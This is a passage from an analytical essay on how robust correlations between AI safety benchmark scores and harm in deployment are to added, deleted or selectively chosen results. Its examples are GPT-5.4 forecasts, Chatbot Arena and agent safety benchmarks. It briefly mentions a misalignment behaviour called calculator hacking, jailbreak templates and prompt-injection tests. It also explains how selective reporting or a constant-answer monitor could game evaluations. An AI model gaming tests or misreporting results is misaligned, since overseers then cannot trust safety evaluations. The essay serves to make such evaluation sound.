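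$$r_{\min}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,V r-\varepsilon M^2}{(1-\varepsilon)\,V+\varepsilon M^2}$$

Here V is the variance of the transformed values, M is the furthest they can lie from their centre, and r is their correlation before contamination. The numerator is zero when

$$\varepsilon=\frac{Vr}{Vr+M^2}$$

In the panel of 20, V is 0.0625 and M is 0.5, so ε is 1/6, or 4 results out of 24. The formula also applies to scores on a scale from 0 to 1, because the scale limits them as a bounded function would. For a perfect correlation, the formula becomes V/(V + M²), which gives a breakdown point of 20% here. The breakdown point can't exceed 50%, because values within M of their centre can't have a variance above M².

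The limits protect r less when the panel's scores cover less of the scale. If the standard deviations were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the corners would be 10 standard deviations away and one added result would reverse r. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts scores can't exceed 100%, but 100% is 13 standard deviations above the average for the nine GPT-5.4 categories, so the limit gives little protection.

When the limits do help, the influence function is also more useful. Hampel's rule of thumb is that extrapolating from the influence function is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable slightly beyond half of it. The rule works fairly well in the panel of 20, where r reaches zero at a contamination of 16.7%. At a quarter of that share, the influence function gives a correlation of 0.50, and the exact value is 0.53. At half, it gives 0.20, and the exact value is 0.32.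 Beyond that the approximation becomes misleading, since it puts the zero at 11%.

### Reversing Kendall's correlation

Ranks are bounded whatever values the data take. Croux and Dehon show in *Robustness versus efficiency for nonparametric correlation measures* that the influence functions of Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are also bounded, so a small share of contamination at any one point can shift these correlations by only a limited amount.

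The exact reversal counts are easy to derive when there are no ties. In a panel of n results, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs is τn(n − 1)/2. Adding k results gives a panel of N = n + k with N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of new pairs is

$$\frac{N(N-1)-n(n-1)}{2}$$

The worst case is that every new pair is discordant. An adversary can achieve this by giving each added result a higher proxy score and a lower harm than every result already in the panel, including the earlier additions. The new difference is then negative when

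$$N(N-1) > (1+\tau)\,n(n-1)$$

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the results, so an added result that is just barely the highest on one axis and the lowest on the other lowers it as much as one a thousand times further out.

### Reversing Spearman's correlation

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The squared deviations of the ranks 1 to n sum to (n³ − n)/12, so the numerator of the original correlation is ρ(n³ − n)/12.

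Suppose k is even and half of the additions go to each damaging corner. The old results keep their order and take the middle ranks on both axes, so they still contribute ρ(n³ − n)/12. The added results take the outermost ranks, in exactly opposite order on the two axes. If all N results were in opposite order, the numerator would be −(N³ − N)/12, and the middle ranks would account for −(n³ − n)/12 of that. The added results therefore contribute the rest:

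$$-\frac{(N^3-N)-(n^3-n)}{12}$$

Adding the two contributions gives a negative numerator when

$$N^3-N > (1+\rho)\,(n^3-n)$$

No other arrangement lowers the rank correlation more, and the same condition holds for odd k. Unlike the condition for Pearson's r, it also stays the same if every added result goes to one corner. The other corner is sometimes unavailable, because a panel that already contains a failure rate of zero has no room for a lower one. To reverse a rank correlation, an adversary can instead put all the added results at the high-score, low-harm corner.

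### How much contamination the rank correlations can take

For a perfect correlation in a large panel, the two conditions become N² > 2n² and N³ > 2n³. Kendall's correlation reaches zero when the added results make up 1 − 1/√2, or 29.3%, of the enlarged panel. For Spearman's, the share is 1 − 1/∛2, or 20.6%. Davies and Gather obtain both figures in their rejoinder. Relative to the original panel, the additions amount to 41% of n for Kendall and 26% of n for Spearman. A perfect correlation takes the most additions to reverse, so in a large panel an adversary can reverse any Spearman correlation with at most about one added result for every four existing ones.

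Spearman's correlation has a breakdown point below 25%. The formula for bounded scores would give exactly 25%, because evenly spaced ranks have a variance of M²/3, but the formula doesn't account for ranks changing when results are added. The added results take the extreme ranks and push the old results toward the middle, where they contribute less to the correlation.

A third rank-based coefficient, the quadrant correlation, uses even less information. It is the share of results that fall on the same side of both the median proxy score and the median harm, minus the share that fall above one median and below the other. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw give it a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible, but Hampel cites 25% from Grize's thesis.

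The two figures come from placing the bad data in different positions. If the additions are split evenly between the corners, the medians don't move, and cancelling a perfect correlation takes as many additions as there were original results. If all k additions are in one corner, the medians move, and k of the original results end up above one median and below the other. The coefficient becomes (n − 3k)/(n + k), which is zero when the additions make up a quarter of the enlarged panel. A reversal count must use the most damaging positions, so 25% is the relevant figure, and Kendall's correlation is harder to reverse than the quadrant correlation in this case.

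More robust coefficients are usually less precise. The table gives each coefficient's efficiency, its precision relative to Pearson's r when both variables are normal and unrelated. A coefficient with an efficiency of 40% needs about two and a half times as many results to be as precise as Pearson's r. The last row is for wrapping, the method Raymaekers and Rousseeuw recommend. It does not change values within 1.5 robust standard deviations of the centre, folds values between 1.5 and 4 back towards the centre, and replaces anything further out with the central value.

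| Coefficient | Added share that cancels a perfect correlation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, unbounded data | 0% | 100% |
| Spearman | 20.6% | 91% |
| Kendall | 29.3% | 91% |
| Quadrant | 25% (50% if split between corners) | 41% |
| Wrapping | 25.1% | 89% |

The figure for wrapping assumes that the additions don't disturb the estimates of centre and spread used to scale each column. Croux and Dehon prefer Kendall's correlation to Spearman's because it is slightly more robust and, except when the variables are unrelated, slightly more efficient.

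### The nine GPT-5.4 categories again

In the panel of nine categories, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing both have a proxy score of 0.0, so the formulas for panels without ties don't strictly apply, but the numerators are small enough to work out directly.

For Kendall's tau, there are 28 concordant pairs and 7 discordant ones, a difference of 21. The first added result can create 9 discordant pairs, the second 10 and the third 11. The difference falls to 2 after two additions and to −9 after three, so the reversal count is three.

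For Spearman's correlation, the numerator computed from the ranks is 46.5. The first added result can lower it by 22.5 and the second by 27.5, which leaves −3.5 and a correlation of −0.03, so the reversal count is two. Breaking the tie in either direction changes the starting numerator to 46 or 47 but changes neither count.

The additions that reverse Spearman's correlation don't have to look unusual. Suppose OpenAI added two categories with test failure rates of 21.1% and 21.2% and production rates of 3.6 and 3.5 per 100,000, respectively. These values are barely outside the panel's existing ranges. Spearman's correlation would fall from 0.78 to −0.03. Kendall's would be 0.04, and Pearson's r, which has almost no robustness, would still be 0.07.

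The ranking of the three coefficients depends on which results are admissible:

| Admissible region | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible failure rate and production rate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Observed ranges only | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If added results must stay within the observed ranges, they can tie the highest or lowest existing value but can't go beyond it. These ties make each addition change a rank correlation less, so reversing Spearman's correlation takes three added results instead of two. Both rank correlations reverse after adding two results that fail as many prompts as harassment but are as rare as self-harm, and one that passes every prompt but is as common as sexual content.

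A rank correlation protects against results that are extreme in size, but much less against results that are merely in the wrong order. The simulated forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 show this too. Across all 20 categories, forecast and realised rates have a Spearman correlation of 0.83, which takes five added results to reverse, and a Kendall correlation of 0.68, which takes six. Pearson's correlation on the log scale is 0.88. Reversing it also takes five added results if they are 2 standard deviations out on both axes, but only two if they are 3 standard deviations out.

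### When a robust correlation helps

People often recommend a robust correlation when a few results might distort r. The case for it is strongest when the extreme values are mistakes, and the deployment-simulation study contains one. When Williams and colleagues registered their analysis plan, they entered GPT-5.2's production rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They later corrected the error and noted that it had made their method look better against the baseline that reuses the previous model's rates.

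The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 production rates have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 across the 20 categories. The wrong figure, a single copying error, would have lowered it to 0.78, but would have lowered Spearman's correlation only from 0.88 to 0.87.

But an extreme result can also be correct. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw illustrate their method by correlating log temperature with log brightness for 47 stars in the cluster CYG OB1. Most of the stars follow an upward trend, but four red giants, which are cool and very bright, make Pearson's correlation −0.21. After wrapping, it is 0.57. The measurements of the red giants are correct, but these stars belong to a different population from the others.

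An astronomer who wants to describe the other 43 stars can reasonably set the giants aside, but a safety evaluator would find it harder to justify excluding a result that doesn't fit, because it may be the harm that people most need to know about.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the obvious test case. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, so the forecast erred in the dangerous direction by being too low. The behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied.

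Spearman's correlation doesn't hide this error, though some other robust correlations do. Calculator hacking has the second lowest forecast but the thirteenth lowest production rate, and this gap of 11 places accounts for more than half of the panel's total squared rank differences. Without it, Spearman's correlation would be 0.92 instead of 0.83.

Wrapping would hardly change it either, because wrapping treats each column separately, and calculator hacking has an unusual combination of values but isn't very extreme in either column.

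Other methods look at both columns together. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) searches for the half of the data that forms the tightest cloud and estimates the correlation from that half. It was the best method overall in Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's simulations. It would almost certainly leave out calculator hacking, which is far from the other 19 categories. Its squared distance from their centre, taking their spread and correlation into account, is about 30, whereas 99% of points from a normal distribution would be below 9.2.

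Leaving out calculator hacking raises Pearson's correlation on the log scale from 0.88 to 0.95. An evaluator who reported only the higher figure would rate the forecasts more highly because they missed one category so badly that the method discarded it. That seems clearly wrong if the purpose is to tell readers how far they can rely on the forecasts.

Rank correlations have a related weakness because they ignore how large a harm is. Fabricated facts already have the highest production rate of the 20 categories, so if they became ten times as common while the forecast stayed the same, neither Spearman's nor Kendall's correlation would change.

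### Using a robust fit to find the exceptions

But a robust method can also be a good way to find the results that don't fit. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw estimate the main pattern from the wrapped data, then measure how far each case in the original data lies from that pattern. The red giants have little effect on the estimate, so they stand out clearly against it.

An ordinary fit is worse at detecting outliers because an outlier pulls the fit towards itself. If calculator hacking is included when estimating the averages, spread and correlation, its squared distance drops from about 30 to about 12. That is still unusual for a single point, but if a panel had several such errors, all of them could be missed because each would make the others look more normal.

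An evaluator who finds an exception can look for its cause. Williams and colleagues did this by separating two sources of forecasting error. They had GPT-5.4 write new responses to its own production conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real traffic. The model and the source of the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these responses with the ones GPT-5.4 had written for GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of using older conversations.

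For the categories with the largest errors, including calculator hacking, most of the error arose because the environment differed from production. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in the sampling pipeline, which they say they have since fixed. Realistic tool use remains harder to achieve, because the result of a search or a file operation depends on things outside the conversation.

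Separating calculator hacking from the other 19 categories is informative here. The correlation of 0.95 describes how well the simulation ranked and scaled those 19, while the 21-fold error on calculator hacking points to a fault in how the simulation reproduced the production environment. Reporting only one of these numbers would be misleading. The ordinary correlation across all 20 categories is 0.88, but a reader who saw only that figure could not tell that one category caused most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

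## How this count differs from confidence intervals, deletion tests and hidden-selection estimates

Analysts have well-developed methods for measuring how much a correlation depends on a few reported results, such as the one for calculator hacking. Most published correlations also come with a confidence interval. Both calculations use only the results already in the panel, so a correlation can look solid by both measures and still reverse after a few results are added.

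### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval shows how much a correlation would vary if the evaluator drew new samples of the same size from the same population. The usual method for Pearson's r, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, first stretches r onto a scale where its sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

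The interval is z plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back to the original scale. For the correlation of 0.91 that Williams and colleagues found across 60 category–deployment pairs, the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.95.

That interval is probably too narrow, because the 60 pairs cover the same 20 categories in three releases. If the repeats added no information, the effective sample size would be 20 and the interval would be 0.78 to 0.96. Both intervals are far from zero, but adding 14 results at 2 standard deviations on both axes would make the correlation negative.

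In a normal population with a correlation of 0.91, the difference between the two standardised values has a standard deviation of about 0.42. A result 2 standard deviations above the mean on one axis and 2 below it on the other has a difference of 4, more than nine times the standard deviation of that difference. Random sampling from such a population would essentially never produce one. The confidence interval therefore doesn't account for the possibility that the next results come from a different population, or that somebody chose them.

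A larger panel helps with sampling error much more than with selection. Suppose a panel of 10,000 results has a correlation of 0.10. The confidence interval is about 0.08 to 0.12, so chance is a very poor explanation for the positive sign. But adding 112 results at 3 standard deviations, about 1.1% of the panel, would reverse the correlation. With a million results, the interval would be ten times narrower, but reversing the correlation would still take added results equal to about 1.1% of the panel.

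In a small panel, the confidence interval may already include zero. For the nine Challenging Prompts categories, Pearson's correlation is 0.40, with an interval of −0.36 to 0.84. This interval already shows that the sign is in doubt, so reporting that two added results within the observed ranges would reverse the correlation adds little. The count is more informative for Spearman's correlation of 0.78, because two added results can reverse it too, even though its interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95 excludes zero.

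### Deletion tests

A deletion test finds the smallest set of reported results whose removal would change the conclusion. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) develops one for economics, where a study of one population often guides policy for another. If the sign of an effect depends on a handful of households, the effect may well have the opposite sign in a slightly different population.

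Testing every set of observations that could be removed is rarely practical. With 400 observations there are more than a billion ways to remove four, and at one second per analysis, testing them all would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues use influence functions to score each observation by how fast the estimate changes as that observation's weight falls. They select the observations whose removal would most weaken the conclusion according to these scores, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data, and add up their scores to predict the effect of removing them all. Then they rerun the analysis without those observations. If the conclusion changes, it was fragile. If it holds, removing a different set might still change it.

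In a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, removing a single household reverses the sign of the estimated effect on profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample reverses the sign for some health outcomes. Other results held even with 10% of the data removed.

Broderick and colleagues show that this fragility arises when the effect is small compared with the noise in the data, even without gross outliers or a wrong model. It doesn't disappear as the sample grows. For that reason, standard errors don't capture it, much as they don't capture the 1.1% in the example above.

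For the nine Challenging Prompts categories, the slope of the regression line is 1.88 and has the same sign as r. A category with a failure rate one percentage point higher has about 1.88 more incidents per 100,000 responses in production. According to the influence scores, removing extremism, self-harm, harassment and non-violent wrongdoing would lower the slope most. The sum of their scores predicts a fall only to 1.21, but refitting the line to the other five categories gives a slope of −0.62. Removing three or fewer categories never reverses the sign, so the deletion count is four, compared with a reversal count of two within the observed ranges.

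The prediction is so far off because harassment, which has the highest score on the test, pulls the fitted line towards itself, as calculator hacking does in an ordinary fit. Harassment therefore lies close to the line, and its influence score is misleadingly low. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found this failure and several others even in regressions with one explanatory variable. One of the others is masking, in which several outliers make one another hard to detect.

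They compared several methods on cases where removing under 1% of the data reverses a sign. Only a greedy search passed every test. It removes the most damaging observation, reruns the analysis and repeats. But on the nine categories, a greedy search on the slope first removes harassment and then sexual content, and needs five deletions when four are enough. With nine results, an evaluator can check every subset. For large data sets, *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) offers a faster method that handles millions of observations, and notes that someone could misuse it to find records whose inclusion or removal steers an estimate.

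A deletion count also needs a baseline, since some set of observations is always the most influential. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives how large the maximum influence should be under ordinary random sampling, so analysts can test whether the observed influence is excessive. The expected maximum depends on how heavy the tails of the data are. The reversal count has no such baseline, because the added results are hypothetical and have no sampling distribution until someone specifies how they might arise.

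### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public site where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and calculates its chance of beating another from the difference between their scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the deletion method to 57,477 human votes from the GPT-4 era and found that removing two votes changed the top-ranked model.

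The two leaders were both preview versions of GPT-4, with very similar scores. In the two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such unexpected losses lower a leading model's score far more than ordinary losses do. Removing both votes was enough to put the second-placed version first.

This shows that the votes could hardly separate the top two models, not that the whole ranking was worthless. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, was much more robust. Its top model changed only after 92 of 3,355 judgements (2.7%) were removed, although it compared only six models.

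The count for Chatbot Arena concerns votes already in the data. Earlier vote-rigging research, which Huang, Shen and colleagues cite, studied added votes and found that a few hundred could change the top rankings in a data set of about 1.7 million votes.

### Surviving deletion does not imply surviving addition

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) is a clear example, although it concerns company management, not safety. Siddiqui and Perera had language models forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as moving staff to a different shift or introducing an AI voice agent. They ranked 12 models by the quality of these forecasts, and again by the quality of their forecasts for 33 real organisational changes. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92.

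The paper reports three checks on this correlation. Removing any one model left it at 0.90 or higher. The real changes came from four sources, and removing any one source left the correlation at 0.73 or higher. A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, gave an interval of 0.50 to 0.92. The bootstrap resampled the real changes but kept the same 12 models, so none of these checks involves a thirteenth model.

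By the formula for Spearman's correlation, adding one worst-case model would lower the correlation to about 0.51, adding a second to about 0.21, and adding a third to −0.02. Each added model would have to rank first on the benchmark and last on the real changes, or the other way round. None of the 12 models did this, and the largest disagreement was for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes. The reversal count of three is a good reason not to treat the 12 models as representative of all future models, but it is not a reason to expect a reversal.

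The two tests give different results when the correlation is perfect. If both rankings had put the 12 models in the same order, any smaller set of them would also be in the same order, so no deletion could lower the correlation, but four additions would still reverse it.

A correlation that reverses when one result is deleted can still take many added results to reverse. Suppose 19 results lie close together at the bottom left of a plot, with a slightly negative correlation among themselves, and a twentieth lies far away at the top right. Pearson's r is strongly positive because of that one result, and deleting it makes r negative. Reversing r by adding results inside the observed ranges would take nine, because the distant result has so much weight. An evaluator with only the reversal count could easily miss that the positive correlation depends on a single result, so it makes sense to calculate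 the deletion count too.

### Results that the reader never saw

The idea of counting unseen results goes back at least to 1979, when the psychologist Robert Rosenthal considered the worry that journals publish the studies that find an effect while the rest stay in researchers' file drawers. His file-drawer number is the number of unpublished studies, finding no effect on average, that would make the combined evidence statistically insignificant.

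Each of K published studies has a score Z, the size of its effect in standard errors. With X hidden studies whose scores average zero, the combined score is the sum of the published scores divided by √(K + X). For a one-sided test at the 5% level this must exceed 1.645, so the evidence loses significance when

$$X > \frac{\left(\sum Z_i\right)^2}{1.645^2}-K$$

Ten published studies with Z = 2 could withstand 137 hidden studies with an average Z of 0, but the answer depends heavily on that assumed average. If it were −1, thirteen hidden studies would be enough to make the combined result nonsignificant.

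The assumption about hidden results also matters for a correlation. Suppose someone adds k unrelated results to the 60 category–deployment pairs, with the same averages and spread as the original data but no correlation. They barely change the numerator of r but enlarge the denominator, so r shrinks to about nr/(n + k), where n is 60. It would take roughly 700 of them to make the correlation insignificant, and on average no number would make it negative. A file-drawer number for this panel would therefore be about 700, while its reversal count is 14 at 2 standard deviations, a difference due entirely to what the hidden results are assumed to be like.

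*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) adapts Rosenthal's approach to model rankings. A developer may test several variants of a model privately and submit only the one that scores highest. Even if no variant is truly better than a rival model, the highest-scoring of many is likely to beat it by luck. Yang and Chen calculate the largest number of variants, including the submitted one, for which a published lead would remain statistically significant.

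Hidden-selection estimates first divide the lead by its standard error to get z. If the developer tested only one model, z must exceed 1.645. For k variants, the calculation uses the worst case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival, and finds the probability that the best of them would lead by at least z standard errors. The lead survives if this probability is at most 5%.

The probability also depends on how similar the variants are. Testing more identical variants doesn't increase the chance of a lucky score, because they all get the same score, but that chance grows with each added variant when scores vary more independently. Nobody outside the company can measure this similarity, so the result is a curve that plots the number of variants against the assumed minimum correlation between their scores.

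For the top-ranked model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, z was 2.61. The probability that one model would get a lead that large by luck is about 0.0045. The lead would therefore stay significant at the 0.05 level if up to 11 variants had been tested, whatever the correlation between their scores, since 11 × 0.0045 is just under 0.05. If the correlations were similar to those in public families of models, the limit would rise to between 13 and 17 variants. One developer is known to have tested 27 variants on another platform. For the lead to stay significant with that many, the correlations would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

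It is easy to choose the wrong correlation. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the test questions, but only 0.46 for the average score that the leaderboard uses for ranking. That average gives each benchmark equal weight, so random variation on the smallest benchmark dominates it. Resampling whole subjects within the largest benchmark, instead of single questions, raised the figure to 0.92.

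Hidden variants hardly matter for most of the leaderboard. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were not statistically significant even if each developer had tested only one variant. When random error alone could explain a result, as it could for a small panel whose confidence interval includes zero, there is little point in calculating how much selection it would take to overturn that result.

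In Yang and Chen's calculation, the hidden variants scored lower than the winner, and they weaken its lead only because trying more variants gives more chances of a lucky high score. The reversal count instead assumes that hidden results are as damaging as the admissible region allows. But all three calculations concern results that the reader never saw, and a reversal count is most useful when read this way, as the number of sufficiently damaging results that would have to be missing from the panel for the sign to be wrong.

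On this reading, the correlation for OpenAI's simulated forecasts deserves much more trust than the one for its Challenging Prompts. Challenging Prompts leave out 11 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues track, and adding one to three results would reverse the correlation. The simulated forecasts leave out no categories, and reversing their correlation would take 14 missing results with errors of about 300-fold.

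### Four different thresholds

Broderick and colleagues distinguish three ways a finding can fail. It can lose statistical significance, change sign, or become significant in the opposite direction. A correlation can also fall to exactly zero. The number of results required may differ greatly between these outcomes. In the Mexican microcredit data, removing one household changes the sign of the effect, but producing a significant effect with the opposite sign requires removing 15.

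The table gives the counts for worst-case additions to two panels. The additions to the simulated forecasts lie 2 standard deviations from the average on both axes. Significance is based on a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Simulated forecasts, r = 0.91, n = 60 | RehearsalBench, ρ = 0.92, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No longer significant | 9 | 1 |
| Negative | 14 | 3 |
| Significantly negative | 22 | 7 |

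The two correlations are almost equal, but the one from the smaller panel is much easier to overturn by any of these standards. The significance tests assume that every result is a random draw, but the added results are chosen deliberately. The first and last rows therefore describe what a reader would conclude from the enlarged panel if nobody disclosed how the additions were chosen.

Cancelling a Pearson correlation never takes more additions than reversing it, if the admissible region has no gaps and includes the averages. If any k results make r negative, we can move them gradually to the averages, where they have no effect on the numerator. The numerator changes smoothly from negative to positive, so it must pass through zero. A rank correlation changes in jumps, so it can skip zero, as Spearman's does when the third model takes it from 0.21 to −0.02.

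Oster's delta, a robustness measure that economists use widely, compares the influence of variables missing from a regression with the influence of those included. Economists usually report the value of delta at which the true effect could be exactly zero, and regard a value above 1 as reassuring. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2026) shows that the effect can change sign at a smaller value of delta, without passing through zero.

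In data from a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, the delta needed to explain away the effect has a magnitude of 32, but a delta of only 0.586 is consistent with an effect of the opposite sign. This can happen because the possible effects at a given delta are solutions of a cubic equation, and a new solution can appear on the other side of zero without an existing one crossing it. Masten and Poirier prove that the threshold for a change of sign is at most 1 unless the analyst also limits the size of the bias. Readers can therefore be badly misled if they assume that reversing an effect takes at least as large a delta as explaining it away.

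### Adding a control variable

An evaluator can also change the sign without adding or removing any results, by adding a control variable. If results are the rows of a table, this adds a column. The partial correlation between the proxy score x and the measured harm y, after controlling for a third variable v, is

$$r_{xy\cdot v}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xv}\,r_{yv}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xv}^2)(1-r_{yv}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for v, is negative whenever the product of v's correlations with x and y is larger than the original correlation. Controlling for one well-chosen variable can therefore reverse the sign in a panel of any size, whereas the number of added results needed for a reversal grows with the panel.

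Across the nine Challenging Prompts categories, GPT-5.4's test scores have a correlation of 0.399 with its production rates. Controlling for the production rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, reduces this to a partial correlation of −0.01. GPT-5.2's rates have a correlation of 0.413 with the test scores and 0.971 with GPT-5.4's production rates, and the product of these, 0.401, is almost equal to the original correlation. Once an evaluator knows how common each category was in the previous release, the test scores add essentially no linear information about how common it is in the new one. Nine categories are too few to be sure of this, but it fits the poor record of Challenging Prompts in predicting changes between releases.

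Other controls have no such justification. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) studies the effect of searching a large pool of variables for one that gives the desired signs. In simulations with 20 observations and weak true effects, a million columns of random numbers contained at least one suitable variable in more than 94% of runs. With 100 observations, stronger effects and little correlation between the explanatory variables, even 100 million columns contained none.

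Another example uses real data from a study of gene activity in the eyes of 120 rats. One gene had a coefficient of −0.018 in a regression with 16 controls. Adding one more control, chosen from about 19,000 candidates, changed the coefficient to 0.214 and made it significant at the 10% level. The added control also improved the usual measures of model fit, so a reader would have had no obvious reason to object.

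Hu and Yang suggest two ways to check a suspicious control. The first is to test whether standard methods for choosing variables would select it from a pool of similar ones. The second is more direct: repeat the analysis on independent data, where a control that worked only by coincidence is unlikely to work again. GPT-5.2's production rates were already a natural baseline before anyone calculated the partial correlation, and an evaluator could test the same control on the next release.

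## Which added results a developer or auditor could obtain

A reversal count depends on its admissible region, and a rectangle on a scatter plot contains many points that no real system would produce. The two corner results that would reverse Pearson's r for the nine GPT-5.4 categories are hypothetical. Whether anyone could find two real categories like them depends on which systems exist, what it costs to measure them and who chooses the panel.

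Someone who invents results can place them anywhere, but another evaluator can catch the fabrication by repeating the tests. Selection is harder to catch because every reported number is genuine and will hold up when somebody checks it. By selection alone, a developer could report a positive correlation even though everything it had measured pointed the other way, if four things were true:

1. Some genuine results lie far from the trend.
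2. The developer can find them.
3. They qualify for the panel, so leaving them out distorts it.
4. Readers cannot see what the developer left out.

Under the same conditions, a critic could do the reverse and discredit a useful proxy by adding off-trend results. The first premise is easy to support, but the second is usually the weakest because finding an off-trend result requires measuring harm as well as obtaining a proxy score.

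### Systems far from the trend

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. The benchmarks are for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Higher scores mean safer, the opposite of OpenAI's unsafe percentages. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. In another, AgentHarm, the model itself receives requests to carry out harmful tasks.

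Among the 18 models that completed R-Judge, AgentHarm and a third benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B recognised the smallest share of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, 4%, and had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. It was 2.2 standard deviations below average on the R-Judge measure and 1.6 above average on AgentHarm, which places it close to a corner of a plot of the two scores. AgentHarm gives a failed attempt at a harmful task the same credit as a refusal, so part of the high score may reflect weak tool use. Neither benchmark measures harm in real use, but Llama-3.1-8B shows that an ordinary published model can be extreme in opposite directions on two safety measures.

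An evaluator can also build an odd system on purpose. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A system that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision is π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score is therefore

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

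In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the score is 0.690. Wang and colleagues point out that this beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini, the model best at recognising harmless records, scored only 0.702.

Adding this system would do little to reverse a correlation. Sixteen models scored higher, and its F1 is close to the average of about 0.72 for the 18 models with enough published detail to calculate it. A result that close to average on one axis barely changes the numerator of Pearson's r, however harmful the system is.

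The opposite constant answer, "harmless", could do more damage under specificity, another R-Judge score, which measures the share of harmless records a model recognises as harmless. A system that always gives this answer gets a perfect specificity of 1, and one line of instructions would be enough to make it. If an evaluator used specificity to predict how well models would work as safety monitors, this system would have the best possible score and let every unsafe action through. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, prevents either constant answer from scoring well because it gives both 0.5.

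### Reruns move results much less than prompts do

The easiest way for a developer or auditor to get more results is to repeat a test and keep the score that suits them best. Wang and colleagues estimated how much a model's score could vary depending on which questions happened to be in the test. Across five of their tests, the worst-case standard error was 13–25% of the standard deviation between models. They ran each model once, so these figures exclude any variation from running a provider's system again.

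Even if the standard error is 25% of the standard deviation, a result that starts at the average would have to move eight standard errors to land 2 standard deviations away. The most extreme of 100 reruns would move it only about 0.6 standard deviations, and the most extreme of 1,000 about 0.8. Suppose someone did 1,000 reruns on each axis for every added result, always starting from an average one and keeping the most damaging values. They would need more than 80 such results to reverse the correlation of 0.91 in the deployment-simulation study, compared with 14 results at 2 standard deviations.

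Rare harms are an exception if the sample is small. At GPT-5.4's production rate for extremism, 4.6 per 100,000, a sample of 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing no cases. An evaluator who drew several samples of that size could easily report one with a rate of zero. In a sample of 700,000, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-5.4, the expected number of cases is 32.

Someone choosing which weeks of a deployment to include would also have some control over the measured harm, whether or not the differences between weeks are real. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more between weeks of a single deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation is probably real, because OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during those deployments.

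Changing the prompts can change proxy scores much more than rerunning the same prompts. Wang and colleagues tested 22 models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. With a single well-known role-play template, 11 models refused every harmful request and got a perfect score. When the scores were averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score. An evaluator could therefore give half the models a perfect score by reporting only the first template.

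Changing the scoring rule can have a similar effect without any new run. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the text it reads. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items. Excluding the unusable answers gives the model a safety score of 32%, counting them as successful attacks gives 12%, and counting them as safe gives 74%. The gap between the last two scores is about 2.5 times the standard deviation between models.

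A developer can also vary the model's reasoning effort, meaning how much it thinks before it answers, and test every setting in an afternoon. But the developer can measure a separate harm rate for a setting only if enough people use it and the logs record which setting was used.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection in AI evaluation comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. They collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta made one of the 27 public, and it took second place.

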